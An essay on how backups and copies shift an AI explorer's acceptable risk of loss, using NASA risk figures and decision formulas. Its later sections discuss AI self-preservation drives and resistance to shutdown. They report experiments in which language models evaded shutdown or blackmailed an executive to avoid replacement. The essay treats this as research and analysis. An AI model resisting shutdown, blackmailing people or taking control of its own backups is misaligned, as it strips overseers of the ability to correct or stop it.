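# How copies and backups change an AI's willingness to explore dangerous places

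## Copies, backups and the risks that human explorers accept

People who explore the deep sea, the polar ice and space weigh what they might find against the chance that they will not come back. Machines already do much of this work. If an artificial intelligence (AI) steers the machine, people can keep a copy of its software somewhere safe and start it again after an accident, which they cannot do for a human explorer. Both engineering and philosophy bear on how far this should lower the weight the AI gives to dangers to itself, and on which expeditions become worth making as a result.

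A marine biologist and an AI are each offered a dive to see something worthwhile at the bottom of a trench. One in five vehicles that make the dive does not return. If the biologist's vehicle fails, she dies, and if she made the dive five times, she would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving. If the AI's vehicle fails, the vehicle is lost, along with whatever the AI had learned since it was last saved. But the next morning a technician can start an AI with the same skills, the same aims and the same memories up to that save. Over five dives, its owners should expect to lose one vehicle.

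Most people would say the AI has the better reason to go. How much better depends on what the saved version preserves, and everyday words like "copy" and "backup" are too vague to specify that.

### What a backup holds and what it leaves out

An instance, such as the AI in the submersible, is one running process of an AI, with its own memory of what it has done since it started. A copy is a second instance that starts with the same software, values and memories as the first. A backup is a stored, inactive record from which someone can start an instance later. Restoring means starting an instance from a backup after another instance is lost. A fork is the moment when one instance becomes two, which then have separate experiences. After a fork, the instance on deck learns what the instance in the trench sees only if it receives a message.

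Unsaved experience is what an instance has learned or become since its last backup, and it disappears with the instance. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person with humanlike feelings who has an expensive backup procedure once a year. A parachuting accident destroys her. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup five months old, and to her it feels as though she fell asleep in March and woke in August. She has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel suggests that having a backup may be why Shriya was so willing to jump.

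He then makes the backup older. If the last one dated from ten years before the accident, the loss would be far more serious, and if it dated from when she was five, it would be much like an ordinary death. So "it has a backup" is not yet an answer to anything; one has to ask how old the backup is. For the dive this is good news, since the crew can save the AI on the morning it goes down and put only that day's experience at stake. An AI that spends two years under an ice shelf with no link to the surface is in a different position. (Schwitzgebel simply stipulates that Shriya is conscious. The question about risk also arises for an AI that feels nothing, provided it makes choices and its own loss counts for something in them.)

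Software, values and memories are cheap to copy because they are information, but most of the rest of an expedition costs more to replace. Somebody has to buy Shriya's new body. A more expensive example is the Moon lander that SpaceX is building for Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) reports an estimate of 10 to 20 tanker flights to fuel one lander in Earth orbit. Duplicating the lander's flight software is trivial by comparison, but putting a second fuelled lander where the first one was would take the whole series of launches again. An explorer can therefore lose its position even when its software is backed up.

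Launch dates are another. Artemis II, the first Artemis flight with people aboard, had seven possible launch days in April 2026, the 1st through the 6th and the 30th (Wattles, 2026, *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment*). A planetary probe that misses its date may wait much longer. Losing samples is worse still, because a rock core in the hold has no copy and sinks with the vehicle. Photographs are safe once transmitted, but the rest are lost if the vehicle is lost.

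The cost of loss is the total value of everything that disappears or needs replacing when an explorer is destroyed, measured in the same units as the value of the mission. It is never zero, even when no mind is at stake. Wattles reports that before the Artemis I flight of 2022, NASA estimated the chance of losing the Orion capsule, even though nobody would be aboard, and put it at 1 in 125.

### Three situations that people run together

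Suppose the crew of the support ship saves the AI in the morning, its vehicle does not return from a dive, and the crew restores the AI from the backup. Only one instance has run at a time, none ran between the loss and the restoration, and the new instance remembers nothing of the dive. This is Shriya's case. It requires an intact backup and someone willing to start it, and both requirements are easy to overlook.

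Now suppose that the crew forks the AI before the dive, so that one instance goes down and a copy stays at work on deck. The copy keeps running whether or not the vehicle is lost, so it can take over an urgent job at once, without a restart. But it also uses computing power the whole time, and after a few months it will be less of a replacement for the lost instance, because it will have habits and knowledge that the lost instance never had.

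Schwitzgebel has an argument for treating these two situations alike. If someone had installed Shriya's March backup in a second body straight away, there would have been two of her from March on, each living her own life, and nobody would blame one for a crime that the other committed in July. The restored Shriya differs from that second Shriya only in having started later, so she could plausibly say that July's crimes were someone else's. If the argument is right, backups offer less comfort than they seem to, because a person who regards the copy on deck as somebody else has little reason to regard the restored instance as the same diver. The later discussion of identity covers whether it is right. The delay in starting the backup still makes a practical difference when planning a dive.

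On some expeditions, nobody expects the explorer to return. For example, a vehicle may carry only enough power to dive to the bottom and transmit for six hours. "Risk" is the wrong word here because loss is practically certain. The operators expect to lose one vehicle and one instance in exchange for whatever data the vehicle sends back. A backup on shore may keep the AI's skills available for other work, but it does not bring this instance home, and an AI that understands its orders knows this before it leaves.

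The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* (2026) states that if a lander meets with a catastrophe, NASA will have no means of rescuing the astronauts from space or from the lunar surface. The lack of rescue makes an accident more likely to kill the crew, but these flights are not one-way trips, because every plan for them ends with the crew back on Earth.

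These situations need to be kept apart because an argument that holds in one often fails in another. It is fair to say that an instance restored from that morning's backup loses only an afternoon. Saying the same about an instance sent to the bottom for good doesn't address what happens to that instance.

### How much danger people accept

The acceptable probability of loss is the highest chance of losing an explorer at which the decision-maker will still send it. Explorers without backups provide a baseline for judging how a backup changes that probability, and the best-documented case is NASA's human explorers.

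*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) defines NASA's term "loss of crew" as death or permanently debilitating injury to one or more crew members. The probability of loss of crew therefore applies to the whole flight, and an accident that kills one astronaut counts the same as one that kills four. Analysts calculate this probability by listing what can go wrong, estimating how likely each failure is from tests and the history of similar machines, and combining the results. This gives a distribution of possible values, and NASA compares its mean with a limit. The mean doesn't show how uncertain the analysts are. If they thought the true chance was equally likely to be 1 in 20 or almost zero, they would report a mean of 1 in 40, just as they would if they were quite sure the chance was 1 in 40.

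The loss-of-crew threshold is a less absolute limit than it sounds. Under the rules that Bayt sets out, a programme has to notify the NASA Administrator when its risk reaches the threshold, and meeting the threshold is not enough by itself to show that a system is safe. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, presents the inspector general's 1 in 30 as an estimate of the danger, but it is a threshold that NASA compares estimates with.

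The table compares NASA's limits with its engineers' calculations. The Artemis and Apollo figures come from the inspector general's report of March 2026, as reported by Spaceflight Now. The others come from Spaceflight Now's 2020 article *NASA review clears SpaceX crew capsule for first astronaut mission*. On commercial crew flights, private companies carry astronauts to the International Space Station.

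| Flights | Loss of crew | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| First two Artemis landings, launch to splashdown | 1 in 30 | Threshold |
| The same, lunar operations only | 1 in 40 | Threshold |
| Commercial crew, 210-day mission | 1 in 270 | Requirement |
| First Crew Dragon flight with astronauts, 2020 | 1 in 276 | Calculated before the flight |
| First space shuttle flight, 1981 | 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 | Calculated at the time |
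| The same shuttle flight | 1 in 12 | Recalculated from later flight data |
| Space shuttle, end of programme | About 1 in 90 | Calculated |
| Apollo | 1 in 10 | Inspector general's comparison |

The dive, with its one-in-five risk, is six times as dangerous as the Artemis threshold allows and 54 times as dangerous as the commercial crew requirement allows. The two limits differ by a factor of nine, even though astronauts are no more replaceable on a trip to the space station than on a trip to the Moon. The limits differ because of the destination and how safe engineers can make a mission there. Lunar operations account for three quarters of the 1-in-30 risk allowed for a landing mission.

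These numbers depend a lot on what was achievable. Bergin (2015) reports in *NASA evaluating CCP Loss Of Crew and Mishap procedures* that Constellation, an earlier programme to return to the Moon, aimed for 1 in 1,000, which the astronauts' own office had requested. Its engineers found that they could not reach this because of the threat from micrometeoroids and orbital debris, so they settled on 1 in 270, and the commercial crew programme inherited the figure. That also proved too hard for the spacecraft alone. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* therefore sets the companies a limit of 1 in 200, with no more than 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined, and leaves NASA to close the gap to 1 in 270 by other means, such as inspecting the heat shield in orbit. The 1 in 270 figure is thus closer to the best that anyone thought they could build than to a measure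 of how much NASA values an astronaut's life.

Calculations of these risks can be badly wrong. Before the first shuttle flight, the engineers were out by a factor of at least 40. *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), a GAO audit for the US Congress, found that officials in different parts of NASA had several ways of calculating the loss-of-crew figure, which could give different results. NASA declined to publish a figure for Artemis II. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission's management team, said of such numbers, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality" (Wattles). The four astronauts listened in on the review of the heat shield, which had come back cracked and pitted from the previous flight, and accepted the risk without a published figure. They flew on 1 April. Months later one of them, Victor Glover, described a warning of a suspected cabin leak that came 15 minutes before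 a crucial engine burn (Dobrijevic, 2026, *'Cabin leak suspected'*). An estimate such as "one in five" for the danger of exploring a trench is probably a guess too.

Earlier explorers accepted far greater risks than a dive with a one-in-five chance of loss. Of the roughly 270 men who left Spain with Ferdinand Magellan in 1519 to find a western route to the Spice Islands, about 90 got home, including 55 who had come back early on a single ship. Since people without backups have taken such risks, an AI's willingness to take them does not show that its backup is the reason.

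The worst case is Sir John Franklin's search for a northwest passage. *Franklin expedition lead exposure* records what happened to the 134 men who left England on two ships in May 1845. Five turned back at Greenland for medical or disciplinary reasons, and three died during the first winter. In September 1846 ice trapped both ships north of King William Island, and another 21 men, including Franklin, died over the next 19 months. On 22 April 1848 the remaining 105 left the ships and walked south, but none survived.

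The deaths of all 129 men don't show how much risk they had accepted. Nobody had given them a figure, and because the same ice trapped both ships, the deaths were closer to one piece of bad luck than to 129 separate ones. Most of what the men had learned in three years about the ice and the coast never reached England, and searchers did not find the wrecks until 2014 and 2016.

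## How a backup changes the decision to go

Take one explorer and one trip. The trip is worth V if the explorer comes back, and it costs C to run either way. The probability of loss is p, and the cost of loss is L. On average, going beats staying at home when

(1 − p)V − pL − C > 0

Solving for p gives the acceptable probability of loss:

(V − C) / (V + L)

The numerator, V − C, is the value of a successful trip minus its running costs. The denominator, V + L, is how much worse the outcome is when the explorer is lost than when it returns, because the expedition then incurs the loss L and also misses out on V. A backup changes only L.

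Let V be 10 and C be 1. These figures and the values of L below are illustrative, not measured. If the explorer is irreplaceable and L is 1,000, the limit is 9/1,010, or about 0.9%. If the explorer is an AI with a recent backup and a cheap body, L might be 5 and the limit 60%. If the same AI steers a unique vehicle, L might be 90 and the limit 9%. The trench dive, with its one-in-five risk, is worth making only when L is below 35, so the AI should make it in the cheap body but not in the unique vehicle.

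L consists of any part of the mind that can't be recovered, the body, and the later missions that the loss delays or cancels. The table breaks L down for an AI with and without a backup.

| Explorer | Mind | Body | Later missions | L | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, cheap body | 996 | 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| No backup, unique body | 996 | 59 | 30 | 1,085 | 0.8% |
| Recent backup, cheap body | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 60% |
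| Recent backup, unique body | 1 | 59 | 30 | 90 | 9% |

Without a backup, the choice of body hardly affects the decision, because losing the mind would far outweigh the other losses. Once the mind is backed up, the decision depends almost entirely on the body and the later missions. Even a perfect backup, made at the instant of the accident, would raise the risk limit for the unique vehicle only from 9% to 9.1%.

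The later missions a vehicle would have made can be a large part of what is lost with it. Ran, an underwater vehicle that the University of Gothenburg sent beneath Antarctic glaciers, disappeared there in January 2024. Researchers could plan new expeditions only after a large donation, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. SciTechDaily's *Revolutionary Submarine Mysteriously Disappears Without a Trace* gives winter 2026/2027 as the delivery date for the successor. A spare copy of Ran's control software would not have shortened that wait of about three years.

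By the same sum, removing one percentage point of risk is worth (V + L)/100. That comes to about 10 for the AI with no backup and a cheap body, 1 for the backed-up AI in the unique vehicle, and 0.15 for the backed-up AI in the cheap one. If a better hull costs 1 and removes one point of risk, the first owner gains about ten times its cost, the second breaks even, and the third loses money. So a backup gives owners reason to spend less on protection as well as to choose more dangerous places.

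This assumes that somebody knows p, which is doubtful for a place nobody has visited. Before the first shuttle flight, engineers put the risk at 1 in 500 at worst, and later analysts put it at 1 in 12. An owner with a limit of 0.9% would have gone ahead on the first estimate but not the second, while an owner with a limit of 60% would have gone ahead on either. When a loss does less harm, acting on a bad estimate is therefore less dangerous, and this may matter as much as the higher limit itself.

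The sum also leaves out harm to others, and it treats the trip as a single decision between going and staying at home. Real operators use limits of this kind, as the owners of the under-ice vehicle Autosub3 did, but they have to argue about every term.

### The experience lost between saves

The 1 in the "mind" column stands for unsaved experience, and the amount depends on how often somebody saves the AI. Computer engineers face a similar problem with long calculations, which may crash, so they save the calculation's state at intervals, a practice called checkpointing. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) states that a fault destroys half an interval's work on average, whatever the statistical pattern of the faults. An AI saved once a week would therefore lose an average of three and a half days.

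Saving more often means less is lost when the machine fails, but each save takes time. Suppose each save takes time S, the machine fails once every F on average, and saves come T apart. Saving uses a fraction S/T of the time, and failures waste a fraction of about T/(2F). The total time lost is smallest when T is the square root of 2SF. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) calculates a best interval of 1.4 minutes for a machine that fails about once an hour and needs one second per save. An explorer that fails about once in 100 days and needs an hour to send its memory home should send it roughly every 69 hours.

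The formula fits exploration only loosely. A computer can redo a lost calculation, but an explorer may never again encounter what it found that afternoon, so the number of hours lost is a poor measure of the loss. The risk is also uneven. A crew that knows the descent is the dangerous part will save the AI just before it, and will lose much less than half an interval if the AI is lost on the way down. The formula also assumes that the stored state survives the crash. A backup in the vehicle's own memory is lost with the vehicle, so under an ice shelf the relevant interval is the time since the last contact with the surface.

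### Data sent home and data carried home

So far a lost explorer has delivered nothing. Suppose instead that a fraction f of the mission's value reaches home even if the explorer doesn't, because it transmits as it goes. The limit becomes

(V − C) / ((1 − f)V + L)

With f at 0.8 and L at 5, the highest acceptable probability of loss is 9/7, or about 1.3. Because this is above 1, the trip is worthwhile even if loss is certain. In that case the operators receive data worth 8, spend 1 on the trip and lose 5, which leaves them 2 ahead. In general, a one-way trip is worthwhile when fV is greater than L + C.

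Transmission raises the limit much less for an explorer with a lot to lose. With the same f, the limit for the unique vehicle rises only from 9% to 9.8%, and an irreplaceable explorer's limit stays at about 0.9%. A radio link makes one-way trips worthwhile only when little would be lost with the explorer.

The Cassini spacecraft ended its 13-year tour of the Saturn system by plunging into the planet. NASA's *Cassini Spacecraft Makes Its Final Approach to Saturn* describes how it emptied its recorder of all science data and then prepared to relay measurements in near real time as it fell. NASA chose the plunge partly for these measurements and partly to keep Saturn's moons pristine for later exploration. By the end, Cassini carried very little that Earth did not already have, so f was close to 1.

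A probe that has to bring its findings back has a reason to survive even if its mind is backed up, and the reason gets stronger as its hold fills. Suppose its body costs nothing to replace and its mind is perfectly saved, so that L is zero, and its hold contains samples worth 10. A detour to collect samples worth another 2 is worth making only if the risk of loss is below one in six, since above that the probe expects to bring home less than the 10 it already has. If the hold were empty and there were nothing else to collect, any risk short of certainty would be acceptable for the same 2.

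*PRoID* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation. Robots mapped indoor floor plans and had to come within 10 metres of a base station to deliver what they had found. In some runs, the robots could fail at random and lose everything they had not yet delivered. The lifetime formula implies that a robot had about a 42% chance of surviving the whole mission in the milder failure setting and about 31% in the harsher one.

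When no robots failed, teams of two that returned only once, at the end, delivered a map of 58.4% of the area to the base. Failures cut that to 18.8% in the milder setting and 16.5% in the harsher one. Kim and colleagues' rule compares going home now with exploring one more stretch first. For each option, it divides the undelivered information by the time needed to get it home, then multiplies by the chance that the robot will still be working on arrival. The robot turns back when going home now scores sufficiently higher. Teams of two that followed the rule delivered 42.8% in the milder setting and 35.7% in the harsher one. When the rule left out the chance of survival, they delivered 34.0% and 32.3%.

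The rule doesn't include the value of the robot itself. A robot that follows it turns back earlier as failure becomes more likely only because it could lose the map it is carrying. Caution also reduces how much gets delivered when nothing fails. In runs without failures, two robots that reported back every 100 time steps delivered only 32.8%, compared with 58.4% when they returned once at the end.

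### Less to lose, or a taste for danger

All the limits so far are for a risk-neutral explorer, one that judges a choice only by its average outcome. When L falls from 1,000 to 5, this explorer's limit rises from 0.9% to 60% because it has less to lose, not because it has become braver or more reckless.

The AI's attitude to risk is a separate factor in the decision. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs that would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. It describes them with the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth and a larger α means more caution. The function also applies to the explorer if gains and losses are counted as changes in w. With α at 0.01, the limit for the AI with a backup and a cheap body drops from 60% to 58%. The limit for the unique vehicle drops from 9% to 5.5%, and the limit for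 the irreplaceable explorer drops from 0.9% to about four in a million.

A cautious AI with a backup and a cheap body accepts a 58% chance of loss, while a risk-neutral explorer with neither stops at 0.8%. Someone who saw only which of them went on dangerous trips would think the AI was the less cautious of the two. A backup also makes the most difference to a cautious agent, because this kind of caution gives the most weight to large losses.

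Biologists have the same problem when they try to explain why some animals take more risks than others. *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season* (Bednarz and Zwolak, 2022) describes the asset-protection principle, under which an animal that can expect more future offspring should be more careful because it has more to lose. *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish* (Poon and Crampton, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this principle. Sand knifefish hide from moonlight, which makes them visible to predators. Under an artificial full moon, adults in poor condition stayed active longer than adults in good condition. Condition made no detectable difference on dark nights or in juveniles. This evidence is ambiguous, because a thin fish may also gain more from a meal, which would change V as well as L.

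Bednarz and Zwolak's own test mostly went against the principle. They put 273 wild mice in a small unfamiliar box and measured how much each one explored. Neither season nor breeding condition had the effect they expected. But individual mice behaved consistently from one test to the next, even after the researchers allowed for weight and sex. This is roughly what we would expect if the mice differed in temperament.

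*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports a small experiment in which every language model faced the same stakes. Each model controlled a simulated agent with instructions to fetch treasure, by a safe route in some runs and through a lethal poison zone in others. GPT-4o went every time when the route was safe and a third of the time when it was lethal. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always went. These models are now old, and there were probably few trials, since all the percentages are multiples of one sixth. Always going may also reflect obedience rather than boldness. Still, one could not have predicted these choices from the danger alone, and an AI's record of taking risks is weak evidence about what it thinks it stands to lose.

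Designers can also set the cost of loss by accident. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring high numerical rewards, and usually nobody writes down an L. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an idealised agent of this kind and proved that its own death counts for it as a state that pays zero for ever. If all other rewards are positive, zero is the worst outcome available, and the agent avoids certain death. If somebody shifts the same rewards down to between −1 and 0, zero becomes the best outcome and the agent seeks death. The task is the same in both cases, and so would be any backup, but the cost of loss has changed sign. (Whether such an agent has any reason of its own to survive is a question for the next section.)

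### When a failure ends the run

Explorers usually make a series of attempts, learning from each one, and a fatal mistake rules out all later attempts. The standard model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find the good ones while losing as little as possible on the bad ones. With a good strategy, the player tries every machine early, when there is the most time left to use what they learn. Their average shortfall per round, compared with always playing the best machine, shrinks towards zero.

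Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, added the risk of ruin to the bandit problem. The player starts with a budget, wins and losses change it, and play stops for good when it reaches zero. They proved that no strategy can then guarantee the shrinking shortfall, because bad luck at the start can end the game before the player has learned anything. If every round wins or loses one unit and the best machine wins 60% of the time, a player who starts with 5 units and already knows which machine is best will still go broke about 13% of the time. With 10 units, the chance is under 2%. The player should therefore begin with whatever looks good, build up a reserve, and explore more widely later. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) makes the player's aversion to ruin adjustable, which again keeps the player's attitude separate from the stakes.

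A backup and a spare vehicle let an AI explorer continue after it is destroyed. If its owners can restart it for a small L, trying everything early makes sense again. However, the AI restored from the morning's backup doesn't know what destroyed its predecessor. Unless a message got out, or the crew works out what happened, it may choose the same fatal passage again. The backup is least likely to contain the cause of the loss, which may be the most useful thing the lost instance learned.

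Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment a computer could simulate. To keep that guarantee, an agent must keep trying everything, in case the next attempt pays off. If one of those things has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%. They proved that such an agent is certain to be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it permanently loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that near-perfect rewards never last for ever.

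Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, partly because an agent with a copy running on another machine would, on some views of identity, have survived. Their theorem still applies, because it covers any event. If destruction means the loss of every copy and every backup, then either that loss happens or it becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. Backups can delay that loss for a very long time, but an agent that tries everything will eventually try things that threaten the backups too.

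The sensible response is to give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives nothing until some unknown date, then 1 at every step after that. The agent initially thinks it equally likely that the date will come or that it never will. One try is worth making at the start. But if a try at step 100 fails, the agent should put the chance that the date will ever come at only about 1 in 103, and another try would lose more reward than the agent can expect to gain. An agent that reasons this way stops exploring and may miss something good.

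Most learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for instance because somebody periodically resets the agent to its starting point. A backup is only a partial reset, because it restores the AI but not the wrecked vehicle. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) does without resets. It starts from a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent cannot work out by reasoning alone which is which, so it asks a mentor whenever its situation is too unlike anything it has seen. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become steadily rarer. The method needs a mentor who knows the place and can answer in time, but a vehicle deep under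 an ice shelf usually has no mentor who can do either.

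## Why an AI would protect itself, and what a copy changes

So far the owners have decided how much a loss matters. But an AI under an ice shelf, out of contact, makes its own choices, and it may value its survival more than they do. If so, it will turn back from passages its owners would want it to enter. The backup on the ship won't change this unless it also matters to the AI.

An AI may protect itself even if nobody has built in a fear of death. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), argues that without special precautions, a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off. The robot ranks possible futures by how many games it wins, and it can't win any more games once someone unplugs it. It therefore favours actions that make unplugging less likely, for the same reason that it favours good openings. A robot built to map the seabed would likewise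 try to avoid being wrecked, because it couldn't do any more mapping afterwards.

Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The reasoning that gives an AI a motive to protect itself also gives it a motive to explore. More matter and energy help with most goals, and most of both are in space, so Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects such systems to look for them there.

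The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if the agent wants it because it helps to achieve something else. People usually give their own survival some final value. An AI need not, but if its goal concerns the future and it can still help achieve it, it has an instrumental reason to survive. But a vehicle that has used up its six hours of power and sent its last data can do nothing more for the map, so it has no instrumental reason to survive.

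The argument also gives little indication of how strong an AI's reason to protect itself is. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that survival may help an agent achieve one goal but hinder another. An explorer that wants the seabed mapped and wants to respect its crew's wishes may accept an order to shut down halfway through a survey. To predict what it will do, we need to know all its goals and how much each one counts.

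Thorstad also sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, press it, or try to stop anyone from pressing it. The theorem makes six assumptions, including that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers its prospects with the button pressed will press it itself. Suppose a perfect copy would carry on the work as soon as the agent was shut down. If the agent cares only about the work, the two prospects are equally good, and the theorem no longer predicts that it will resist. If resisting takes any effort, the agent does better to leave the button alone.

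Bostrom drew much the same conclusion about software that can easily switch bodies or duplicate itself. For such an agent, preserving one implementation "need not be an important instrumental value". Preserving its goal matters more, because a future version with a different goal would no longer pursue the present one. He suggests that for some purposes we should count these agents by their final values, as "teleological threads", rather than by their bodies or memories. Ten submersibles that swap memories and all want the same seabed mapped would then be one thread, which would continue with nine if one were wrecked. An eleventh with the same memories, edited to want to drill for oil, would belong to a different thread.

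A copy may change what an AI protects without making it less protective overall. An explorer with a good backup could be willing to lose its vehicle but very unwilling to let a technician edit the backup's goals.

### Four explorers with the same copy

Four hypothetical AI explorers differ only in what they want. Each is halfway through mapping a trench and has a copy on the ship that could finish the job.

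One explorer wants the trench mapped and doesn't care who does it, so a copy can substitute for it. If the rest of the map is worth 100, the explorer's survival is worth 100 multiplied by the chance that nobody else would finish. Suppose each instance has an independent one-in-five chance of being destroyed before the job is done, and any one survivor can complete the map. An explorer working alone then values its own survival at 100. That value falls to 20 with one copy, 4 with two and 0.8 with three. These figures leave out the vehicle and any unsaved experience, which a copy doesn't replace. They also assume there is no deadline. If ten instances must finish by the end of the summer and all are fully occupied, losing one could leave a tenth of the map unfinished.

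Another explorer wants to do the mapping itself. A climber who wants to stand on a summit gets little comfort from hearing that her sister has done it, and this explorer may feel the same about the copy on deck. But "itself" could mean this running process, or anything that runs the same software with the same memories. Under the first meaning the copy is no substitute, while under the second it is nearly as good a substitute as it would be for an explorer that doesn't care who maps the trench. A designer who writes "your task is to map this trench" may not have noticed that the sentence leaves this open.

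The explorer that seeks its own reward, like the idealised agent that Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied, has a reason to survive if its rewards are positive, but only because it must survive to keep receiving them. A copy's rewards go to the copy, so they don't make up for the rewards the explorer loses if it is destroyed. They would if the designer defined the agent's future reward to include whatever its copies receive. If all the rewards are negative and the copy's count towards the agent's total, they lower that total, so the agent has a reason to end the copy as well as itself.

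The last explorer values its own survival for its own sake. Like the explorer that wants to do the job itself, it accepts the copy as a substitute only if it regards the copy's survival as its own. The next section discusses whether it would be right to do so. An explorer that rejects the substitute may still go on dangerous trips, because a final value can have any weight. The backed-up AI in the cheap body accepted a 60% chance of loss when it stood to lose 5. If it also values the survival of this instance at 30, it stands to lose 35, and its limit drops to 20%, which is barely enough to justify the trench dive.

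### When self-preservation returns

Even the explorer that only wants the trench mapped has a reason to protect itself when its substitutes are gone or doubtful. Its survival is worth 4 with two copies in reserve, but 100 again if both sink and it is the last one left. It should therefore take large risks early in the expedition and become much more careful as the other copies disappear. To do this, it has to know how many are left, and an instance that has been out of contact for a month doesn't know that.

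A stored backup raises more doubts than a running copy because it does nothing until the crew starts it. The crew may lose or delete it, run out of money, or decide that one trench is enough. Suppose the explorer thinks there is a 90% chance that the crew will restore it and, if they do, a 95% chance that the restored instance will have the same goal. The chance that the work continues is then 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so the explorer's own survival is worth 14.5 out of 100. If it thinks the chance of being restored is only 50%, its survival is worth 52.5.

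Altered goals can do more harm than a missing backup. A restored instance that has lost interest in the trench adds nothing to the map, but one that now works for a rival might destroy the half already made. Omohundro writes that losing one copy among many is "less catastrophic", but that replicated systems would usually still want to preserve themselves, because each can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other system's. But he also expects a system facing complete destruction to accept changes that keep part of its original goal, so the last explorer might agree to become one that maps only half as much.

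The crew could remove most of the explorer's doubts by letting it control its own backups. The explorer would then have less reason to protect the instance in the trench, but it would also be much harder to correct or switch off. Omohundro expects such systems to store their data redundantly and spread their copies across different places. This is sensible engineering when the crew has decided on it, but it would be alarming for the AI to do it unasked. If the crew keeps control of the backups, it will probably have to accept some caution from the explorer.

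### How language models respond to replacement

All of this is about idealised agents. Researchers have tested how language models respond when someone plans to shut them down or replace them, but it isn't clear that the models were trying to survive.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) offers a simpler explanation than a survival drive: the models had been told to finish the task and didn't know which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda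 made clear that shutdown did, the resistance vanished.

According to Thorstad, the resistance also vanished when models learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. If they had been resisting to survive, learning that the shutdown was permanent should have made them resist more. But the message also gave them a good reason to stop, so the result doesn't show the effect of permanence alone. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a similar finding from a Google DeepMind team. Models almost never used sabotage to preserve themselves when the prompts didn't stress how important the goal was.

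In *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested 16 models, all of them now old. Each model handled email for an invented company and learned that it would be replaced later that day. The researchers deliberately closed off the ethical ways of objecting and counted how often each model tried to blackmail the executive in charge. They ran two versions with different replacements. In one, the model had an assigned goal and its successor had the opposite one. In the other, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described a successor with identical priorities and better performance. The table gives the blackmail rates for six of the models, from 100 runs each.

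| Model | Assigned goal, opposed successor | No assigned goal, like-minded successor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |

An agent that cared only about its goal should have been content with a like-minded successor. GPT-4.1 behaved that way and Claude Opus 4 mostly did not. None of the 16 models had a higher rate with the like-minded successor. But both the model's own goal and the successor's changed between the versions, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

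The models' written reasoning fits several explanations. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the successor's priorities, so the doubt about altered goals remained. Anthropic suspects a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. When Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was a test. Bad behaviour in tests like these is not always about survival. In a separate scenario, every model leaked confidential documents at least some of the time to serve an assigned goal, even with a guarantee that nobody would shut it down.

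*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews Anthropic's experiment and one other study, and rates the evidence for self-preservation as weakly positive. Both studies used such striking situations that the scenario design may have caused the behaviour.

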